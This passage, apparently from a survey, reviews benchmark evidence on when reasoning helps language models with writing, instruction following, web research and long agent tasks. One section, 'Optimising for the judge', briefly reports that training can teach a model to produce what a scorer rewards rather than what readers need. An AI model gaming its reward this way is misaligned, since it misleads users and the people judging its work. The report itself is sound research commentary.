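The experts' steps helped all four legal models and most general ones, but lowered the grades of five of the seven reasoning models. Legal experts who read the answers found that having to follow the steps led reasoning models to misapply provisions and invent parts of the analysis. Models did better when they first devised their own steps.

The plain-prompt results also allow a rough test of reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model and matched the experts' details equally well, but R1's grade was 15 points higher. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B, matched the details slightly less well than Llama 3.3 70B, but its grade was also 15 points higher.

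Reasoning training may have made the arguments more coherent without making them more complete. But R1 itself graded the answers, and it may have given higher grades to those that resembled its own. Legal experts agreed with 88 percent of its grades on 380 answers, but only 20 of these answers came from each model, too few to rule out a bias toward one or two models.

### Writing with thinking on and off

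*R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared thinking and non-thinking models on writing and mathematics. It tested writing on WritingBench and HelloBench, two benchmarks scored by model judges. The Qwen3-8B row compares the same model in both modes, while the other two rows compare related models.

| Models compared | WritingBench | HelloBench | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
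| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 71.2 → 71.8 | 71.9 → 72.2 | 86.8 → 96.4 | 20.9 → 67.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Instruct and Thinking | 78.2 → 79.1 | 79.8 → 80.4 | 88.2 → 97.5 | 24.6 → 73.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and R1-0528 | 78.8 → 79.0 | 77.4 → 78.0 | 92.2 → 98.8 | 43.9 → 87.5 |

Writing scores rose by less than 1 point in every comparison, while AIME scores rose by 44 to 49 points. The models had room to improve on the writing tests, since GPT-5 scored 85.9 on WritingBench.

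A model may still do some reasoning with its thinking mode off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* found that Qwen3-8B wrote about 4,000 tokens per AIME answer even with thinking off. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that the lowest setting of Google's Gemini 3 Flash still uses a little reasoning. This remaining reasoning can hide part of thinking's benefit, but it cannot explain the writing results, because turning thinking on in Qwen3-8B still added 46 points on AIME.

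### Following exact instructions

Instruction following is easier to measure than writing quality because a program can check requests such as "use no commas" or "write exactly 100 words". *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on the 541 prompts of IFEval. With thinking on, the share of prompts that each model followed completely fell by 0.6 to 3.5 points. Three of four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family improved by 1.5 to 3.3 points and the fourth stayed the same, so thinking has no general effect on instruction following in either direction.

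The averages are small, but they combine larger gains and losses. In the Qwen3 models, 10 to 20 percent of prompts switched between success and failure. Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints into groups after seeing these results. Thinking raised scores on "planning" constraints, which involve counting or coordinating parts of an answer, by 5.3 points on average. It lowered scores on "precision" constraints, where one wrong character or word means failure, by 8.5 points.

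The same pattern appeared in all four Hunyuan models, which were not used to form the groups. Their scores rose 11 to 20 points on planning constraints and fell 5 to 10 points on precision constraints. This is a useful check because groups chosen after the fact can exaggerate a pattern.

Answer length explains much of the loss in precision. Thinking made the Qwen3 models' answers longer on average, and a longer answer has more places for a stray comma. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the precision loss shrank to about 2 points, while the planning gain stayed at around 4. This check leaves out the cases where thinking changed the length most, so it cannot show exactly how much of the loss was due to length.

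*SyntaxBench* (2026) found a similar loss on tasks that involve manipulating individual characters. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9 percent with thinking off and 81.9 percent with it on. Thinking also makes reasoning models take "some" and "or" literally, according to *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026). In conversation, "some students passed" usually implies that others failed, but it is still literally true if everyone passed.

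### What models lose when they learn to reason

Switching a model's reasoning mode on and off cannot reveal damage that training has done to both modes. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, AAAI 2026) compared models fine-tuned on long reasoning with the chat models they came from. MT-Bench uses GPT-4o to rate conversations out of 10, and the last column shows how often models refused harmful requests. The other scores are percentages.

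| Model | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | MT-Bench | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 77.3 | 67.1 | 8.32 | 95.0 |
| After training as s1.1-32B | 37.3 | 43.8 | 7.98 | 49.4 |
| After training as OpenThinker-32B | 54.2 | 58.1 | 8.16 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 89.8 | 70.5 | 8.11 | 95.6 |
| After training as R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 76.9 | 71.6 | 8.03 | 89.2 |

A program checks IFEval answers, so judge preference cannot explain the losses of 13 to 40 points on that benchmark. The judge's scores on MT-Bench barely differed, so ratings of general quality can miss a serious decline in instruction following. For example, one R1-Distill-Llama-70B answer gave a sensible five-step plan but added the word "the" to a closing phrase that the user had specified exactly.

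Zhao and colleagues then changed how much the models reasoned. When GPT-4o condensed s1.1-32B's reasoning before the model answered, its MMLU-Pro score rose to 69.6, slightly above the original chat model's. The model had apparently kept its knowledge, and long reasoning had interfered with using it, though GPT-4o may have improved the reasoning as well as shortened it. The IFEval score recovered only to 54.2, and with no reasoning it was 42.3. Most of the IFEval loss therefore seems to come from the fine-tuning itself. This agrees with Huan and colleagues' experiment, in which IFEval scores fell just as much after training on direct answers.

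Shorter reasoning was not always better. Condensing it lowered IFEval scores for both OpenThinker models and R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Removing it cut the score of QwQ-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, from 75.6 to 64.5. This may be an unfair test, because QwQ always reasons before it answers, whereas Qwen3 has a mode for direct answers. Removing the reasoning did improve refusals, which rose from 46.0 to 88.5 percent for OpenThinker-32B.

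### Too few steps or no reward?

The gains in writing and judgement may be small because these tasks need little serial computation. If so, thinking should help little even after training with a suitable reward, and a model that answers directly should benefit just as much from that reward. Alternatively, the gains may be small because developers trained models to reason on mathematics and code, where automatic checks supply the reward, so the models never learned to think usefully about an essay. In that case, training with a suitable reward should make thinking more valuable.

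The instruction-following results support the first explanation. A program can check every IFEval constraint, so rewards are equally easy to provide for all of them. Yet thinking helped with counting and coordination but not with exact wording.

Liu and colleagues' analysis of the models' reasoning gives some support to the second. The models often checked and corrected their work in mathematics, but in writing they mostly planned and rarely checked anything. Yet checking a draft can reveal contradictions, repetition or omissions. Models may skip it because their training didn't reward it.

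### Rewards from rubrics and judges

A rubric can replace the answer key by dividing quality into separate criteria. Suppose a rubric for a legal memo gives 5 points for finding the right statute, 3 for applying it to the facts and 2 for noting an exception. A memo that meets only the first two criteria would earn 80% of the full reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that checking a mathematical answer is a special case of this method, with a single criterion. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining checked answers with rubrics did better than using either alone.

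Liu and colleagues used rubrics to teach Qwen3-8B to revise its writing. One model wrote a draft, a judge criticised it, and that model rewrote the criticism as its own reasoning before revising the draft. The researchers kept only revisions that raised the judge's score and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 3,000 of the resulting examples.

They followed this with reinforcement learning, in which DeepSeek-V3.1 compared each answer with a good reference. Beating the reference earned 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. If the answer reward R_a was above zero, the total became

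αR_a + (1 − α)R_p

where α is a fixed weight and R_p rewards useful revisions. A revision counts as +1 if it finds a real problem, proposes a fix that fits the rubric and carries it out in the answer. Otherwise it counts as −1, and R_p is the average. With α set to 0.5 (an invented value), an answer that beats the reference with three good revisions and one bad one earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. A losing answer earns nothing however good its revisions look, which discourages the model from just performing self-criticism.

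| Qwen3-8B after | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| No further training | 71.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 78.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the final drafts only | 76.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the drafts and the revision process | 80.7 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning on answers | 82.2 |
| The same, plus the reward for useful revisions | 83.8 |

Imitating the final drafts added about 5 points, and learning the revision process added another 4. Thinking that includes checking can therefore help with writing. Rewarding useful revisions also shortened the reasoning by about 20 percent.

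Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) tested this more directly in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. They used a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences between answers, to score responses to 7,500 real chat requests. Each model trained with thinking had a counterpart trained on the same reward without it. All the models had first learned from a few thousand example answers. The table gives the models' average scores on three chat benchmarks with thinking off and on. The averages are not percentages, because one benchmark is scored from −100 to 100.

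| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 → 11.5 | 32.1 → 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 → 18.8 | 31.0 → 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 → 19.4 | 35.8 → 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 → 21.1 | 31.8 → 39.2 |

The reward added 15 to 25 points even without thinking, and thinking then added another 3 to 8. If a missing reward had been the main obstacle, adding it should have increased the benefit of thinking, but that benefit grew only for the two Instruct models and shrank for the two base models. On creative writing, the effect of thinking after this training ranged from −3.3 to +4.8 points. Both explanations are therefore partly right. A suitable reward can make thinking useful for some open-ended tasks, but most of the improvement comes from the reward, and models that answer directly can get it too.

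### Optimising for the judge

Model judges measured nearly all these gains, and training can teach a model to produce what scores well instead of what readers need, as DeepSeek found with its helpfulness scorer. The matched runs reduce this problem because both models trained on the same reward, but a model that reasons before answering may also be better at finding what the scorer rewards.

Tests with automatic checks offer some protection. On IFBench, which uses a program to check whether a model followed instructions, Bhaskar and colleagues' reinforcement learning lowered the score in five of eight runs, by up to 2.7 points, while chat scores rose sharply in all eight. The drops are small, but they show that a large gain with one kind of judge may not carry over to a stricter test. Liu and colleagues' model scored within about a point of a comparison model on AIME and MMLU-Pro, so learning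 to revise did not noticeably damage its other abilities.

The gain from reinforcement learning also depends on how the reward is designed. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it raised Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score to 78.4 when the judge compared each answer with a reference, but only to 73.4 when the judge scored each answer on its own. Judges may also score fluent answers too generously. In the teaching exams, the three leading models scored within 0.9 points of one another on the structured interview, but experts who read their answers found real differences. For work like this, blind ratings by experienced teachers, lawyers or editors would be a better test of whether thinking helps.

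## Web research and long tasks with tools

Most of the tests so far score a model's answer to a single question. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a web search or a computer command, reads the result, and repeats until it decides that the task is finished. Tools can supply facts that a small model never stored, but a longer task gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

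### Looking facts up

In November 2026, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced Namazu Small, a reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) compares it on 25 benchmarks with two Nvidia models, Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion parameters) and Nemotron 3 Nano (30 billion). Nemotron 3 Nano and Namazu Small share a pretrained base, so they differ only in their later training. The table shows some of the scores.

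| Benchmark | What it tests | Nemotron 3 Nano | Nemotron 3 Super | Namazu Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Facts that are hard to find on the web | 29.3 | 36.1 | 73.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Similar questions with a fixed set of documents | 33.0 | 38.2 | 50.1 |
| FRAMES | Questions that combine several facts | 82.2 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| SealQA | Questions with conflicting or unhelpful search results | 37.3 | 50.1 | 43.4 |
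| HealthBench | Health questions, graded with doctors' criteria | 47.5 | 53.7 | 40.6 |
| FaithEval | Keeping to a supplied text | 51.2 | 59.1 | 78.3 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Short facts from memory | 9.1 | 18.1 | 6.8 |

Namazu Small scored 44 points higher than Nano on BrowseComp and 2 points lower on SimpleQA Verified. Sakana AI's training therefore made the model much better at finding obscure facts without helping it recall them.

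Search works because it puts the facts in the prompt. The model writes a query, a program runs it and adds the results to the prompt, and the model answers or searches again. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B answered only 18 percent of the FRAMES questions correctly from memory, even with thinking on. With search, all three models in the table scored above 80 percent, and the largest model led by only 1 point.

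However, BrowseComp gives too favourable a picture of Namazu Small. Across the nine web-research benchmarks, Namazu Small averaged 59.9 and Super 54.6, but without BrowseComp the averages are 58.2 and 56.9. The 37-point lead on BrowseComp also shrinks to 12 points on BrowseComp-Plus, where every model searches the same documents. Differences in search tools or in the number of searches could explain part of the larger lead.

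Sakana AI ran these tests itself. Faisal reported in *Sakana's 30B Namazu Small Beats Nvidia's 120B Nemotron Super on 25 Benchmarks* (2026) that two days after the announcement, nobody had published an independent evaluation and the model's parameters were not public. Another small model has also done well at search. Clauday's *OpenSeeker-v2* describes a 30-billion-parameter agent that scored 46.0 percent on BrowseComp after supervised fine-tuning alone.

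### What an agent must still know

BrowseComp questions describe their answers through indirect clues, so searching for the words of the question usually fails. The model has to think of possible answers and check them. If ruling out one candidate takes three searches, an agent with OpenSeeker-v2's limit of 200 tool calls can check 66 candidates. A model that knows enough to narrow the field to 20 will find the answer, while one that starts with 300 has a 22 percent chance.

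The model must also detect when it needs to search and evaluate what it finds. If it has stored a wrong date with high confidence, it may never look up the right one. Super scored higher than Namazu Small by 7 points on SealQA and 13 on HealthBench, which may mean that stored knowledge helps a model choose between conflicting sources or apply them to a patient. Size cannot fully explain these results, though, because Namazu Small also scored lower than Nano on HealthBench.

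### Inkling Small and its larger sibling

Inkling Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, came out in July 2026, two weeks after the larger Inkling. It has 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, while Inkling has 975 billion, with 41 billion active. Inkling Small is still too large to fit on a consumer graphics card.

The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that Inkling Small beats Inkling on several coding and reasoning tests but falls behind on agent tasks. The underlying scores are more mixed in Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026). The first five rows are percentages, and the last two are Elo ratings, which come from comparing models' work in pairs.

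| Test | Inkling Small | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 89 | 87 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 49 | 46 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual accuracy) | 31 | 40 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 55 | 55 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service for a bank) | 15 | 24 |
| GDPval-AA (professional tasks) | 1,269 | 1,237 |
| AA-Briefcase (long office tasks) | 917 | 839 |

Inkling Small lost only the banking test among the four agent tests at the bottom. On the usual Elo scale, its leads on the last two tests mean that judges would prefer its work about 55 and 61 percent of the time, respectively. Artificial Analysis attributes much of the AA-Briefcase lead to better presentation, because the two models met almost the same share of the marking criteria (20 and 19 percent).

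Training probably explains part of this pattern. According to GMagazine, Inkling Small was trained partly with Inkling as its teacher, then had two more weeks of reinforcement learning on coding tasks with tools. That would help it more with software tasks than with serving a bank's customers. It also started training later than Inkling, on an improved mix of data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

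Scores also depend on the harness, the program that runs the tools and controls what the model sees. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* gives Inkling Small 64.7 percent on Terminal-Bench with the best harness, about 10 points more than Artificial Analysis measured. Inkling's score rises by about 9 points, to 63.8 percent. The test setup therefore affected the scores far more than the choice between the two models did.

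### How small error rates add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes t steps with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99 percent accuracy per step, half of all runs have failed by about step 69, and at 99.9 percent, by about step 693. This gain of 0.9 points would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

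Progress on long tasks can therefore continue while scores on short ones seem to level off. To complete a 64-step task half the time, a model needs 98.9 percent accuracy per step. It needs 99.5 percent for 128 steps and 99.7 percent for 256. Each doubling of length requires about half the accuracy gain of the previous one.

The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that every error is fatal. But many real mistakes can be noticed and fixed, as when a program fails its tests. If a model makes an error in 1 percent of steps but fixes 80 percent of those errors, its effective error rate is 0.2 percent, and the point where its chance of success falls to 50 percent moves from step 69 to step 346.

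### What happens during a long run

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from knowledge and planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model was given the knowledge in the dictionary and the plan in the words it received, so it only had to carry out the plan.

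The experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without thinking. All except the two 4-billion-parameter models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69. Larger models went more turns without a mistake than smaller ones, although the task required no stored facts and even an 8-billion-parameter model could do a single step.

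Accuracy also fell as a run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted a chosen share of wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. Even with a fully correct record, most models were somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

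Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their earlier answers were correct, but errors in those answers still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models with thinking on stayed accurate even when every earlier total was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting old turns also helped models without thinking, though this works only when the task does not depend on those turns.

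Thinking also let models do more within a turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the most additions each model could do in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written steps, no model, including DeepSeek-V3, managed more than six. DeepSeek-R1, built on the same base model, managed more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were equally likely at every step, the last three models would have per-step accuracies of about 99.81, 99.95 and 99.99 percent, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points separates 120 steps from 2,176.

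Even with thinking on, larger models lasted for more turns than smaller ones when each turn contained ten additions. Reasoning should therefore let a small model handle longer tasks, but a large reasoning model should handle even longer ones.

A calculator would do this task perfectly, and an agent that can run code should use one. Unlike this task, real tasks also offer many possible actions and ways to undo mistakes. There is some evidence that self-conditioning happens in real tasks too. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs from three benchmarks with more realistic tasks and judged that about 20 percent of the failures on GAIA, 33 percent on WebShop and 48 percent on ALFWorld looked like self-conditioning. These figures depend on their reading, since it is often unclear which step of a real task was the mistake.

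### Token budgets

The benefit of extra tokens depends on how a model uses them. Sinha and colleagues had a Gemma model answer each turn several times without writing out its steps, using as many tokens in total as one attempt with written steps. Taking the most common answer helped only slightly, and far less than writing out the steps. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals had mixed results. It helped Gemma models at first, but the checks filled their context (the text a model can process at once), and accuracy then fell more sharply.

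An agent's context limits how much it can reason during a task. With a context of 256,000 tokens, an agent that writes 500 tokens per step has room for 512 steps, and one that writes 5,000 has room for 51. If the longer reasoning raises per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent, the agent could in theory continue for hundreds of steps, but it will fill its context first unless the harness removes old reasoning.

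Models with similar scores can use very different budgets. Inkling Small and DeepSeek V4 Flash both scored 40 on Artificial Analysis' index, which includes agent tasks. Inkling Small averaged about 24,000 output tokens per task and DeepSeek V4 Flash about 45,000, so by the 2-FLOP rule DeepSeek's model used about twice as much computation to write its answers. Inkling Small also needed fewer turns than Inkling on AA-Briefcase, 34 compared with 81. A single score doesn't show such differences, and neither do results at a single effort setting. Raschka notes that Thinking Machines also published Inkling's Terminal-Bench results over a range of settings.

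The tokens a model reads can cost more than the tokens it writes. If every step adds 2,000 tokens to the record and the model rereads the whole record each time, it reads 2.6 million tokens over 50 steps and 10.1 million over 100. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small* lists a price of $0.30 per million input tokens, so the input would cost about $0.77 for 50 steps and $3.03 for 100. Providers often charge less for text they have already processed, but a task twice as long can still cost far more than twice as much.

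### The case for small models in agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia, argues that agents should use small models by default and large ones sparingly. It counts a model as small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion parameters. The argument has seven premises:

1. Small models already have the skills that agents need. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B, for example, beat GPT-4o at calling tools.
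2. They cost less. Serving a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one with 70 to 175 billion.
3. They are easier to adapt, because fine-tuning takes only a few GPU hours.
4. An agent uses a narrow part of a model's abilities, since its prompts confine the model to a few repetitive jobs.
5. Other programs read the model's output, so following one exact format matters more than knowing many.
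6. An agent can call different models for different steps.
7. Each call leaves a record that developers can use to train a small replacement, with 10,000 to 100,000 examples usually being enough.

The paper also answers the objection that a larger model of the same generation will always understand language better. It argues that developers can fine-tune the small model, let it reason for longer, and divide the work into simple pieces. Another objection is that a large shared model may be cheaper in practice because many customers keep it busy. A specialised model that costs one-twentieth as much per token at full load loses its whole cost advantage if its hardware is busy only 5 percent of the time. The paper accepts that the question of cost is still open.

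The paper examines three open-source agents and estimates that small models could handle 60 percent of the calls in MetaGPT, 40 percent in Open Operator and 70 percent in Cradle. These estimates are based on judgement rather than measurement. If all calls cost the same and a small model costs one-twentieth as much as a large one, moving 60 percent of calls to the small model cuts the bill by 57 percent. If those calls are shorter than the rest and account for only 30 percent of the original cost, the saving is about 29 percent.

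In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, smaller models failed sooner than larger ones even when the work was divided into steps about as simple as possible. This is a problem for the claim that small models are already good enough. Suppose a task takes 50 calls and a large model gets each one right 99.9 percent of the time. It finishes 95 percent of runs. If a small model with 99 percent accuracy takes over 30 of the calls, only 73 percent of runs succeed. The mixed system still costs less per success, at about 0.59 times the price of one large-model run compared with 1.05 for the large model alone, but only if failures are easy to notice and do no damage.

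Thinking helps models carry out long tasks, but Senthil Kumar found that it made Qwen3 models worse at meeting constraints where a single wrong character means failure, and tool calls often have to meet such constraints.

### Training small models for one job

Sinha and colleagues did not fine-tune their models and acknowledge that doing so might change the results. *Terminus-4B* tests a narrow version of the idea in software work. The paper trains Qwen3-4B to run terminal commands for a larger main agent, using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with a model judge that applies a rubric. The small model reads the long build logs and test results in place of the main agent. This cut the main agent's token use by up to about 30 percent compared with having no helper, without lowering its scores on SWE-Bench Pro or an internal set of C# tasks.

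That is good evidence for giving a small model a narrow job, but the large model still planned the work and wrote the code. The 30 percent saving comes from adding a helper of any size, and a large helper would keep the logs out of the main agent's context just as well. A small helper's advantage is that its own tokens cost less.

Training a small model to do the whole job takes more data than the Nvidia paper's rule of thumb suggests. Dominguez's *mini-coder* describes fine-tuning Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to fix software problems, using 400,000 records of a 30-billion-parameter model at work, or about 5.5 billion tokens. One pass through this material takes about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOPs for the larger student by the 6-FLOP rule, which would take about 92 hours on a GPU that sustains 400 trillion FLOPs per second. This is little compute by the standards of the field, but it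 is more than a few GPU hours, and it excludes the compute needed to generate the records.

### Sending hard steps to a larger model

The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends the same division of labour as the Nvidia paper, with small models doing most of the work and large ones taking over for complex reasoning, safety-critical judgements and long documents. Suppose a small model costs one-twentieth as much as a large one and gets 70 percent of steps right, and a check catches 90 percent of its errors. The large model then redoes 27 percent of the steps, so the average cost is 0.05 + 0.27, or 32 percent of the cost of using the large model throughout.

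The remaining errors are harder to deal with. The check misses an error on 3 percent of steps, so even if the large model never fails, only 54 percent of 20-step runs are error-free. With a check that catches 99 percent of errors, 94 percent of runs would be error-free, at nearly the same cost. Routing should therefore work best where tests or other verifiers can catch mistakes, as in much software work, and less well in conversations with a bank's customers.

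List prices alone don't determine the total cost either. A small model may use more tokens, as Qwen-3.5-9B did in the *Switchcraft* study. If it runs for a long time before failing and handing the task to another model, it also adds its own cost and delay.

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* describes the reverse arrangement, in which a small language model learns to call large ones and coordinate their work. The company claims that a later version, Fugu Ultra, matches leading models such as Anthropic's Fable 5 on engineering, science and reasoning benchmarks. The small model saves money only if it calls the large models less often or chooses cheaper ones, because the large models still do most of the work.
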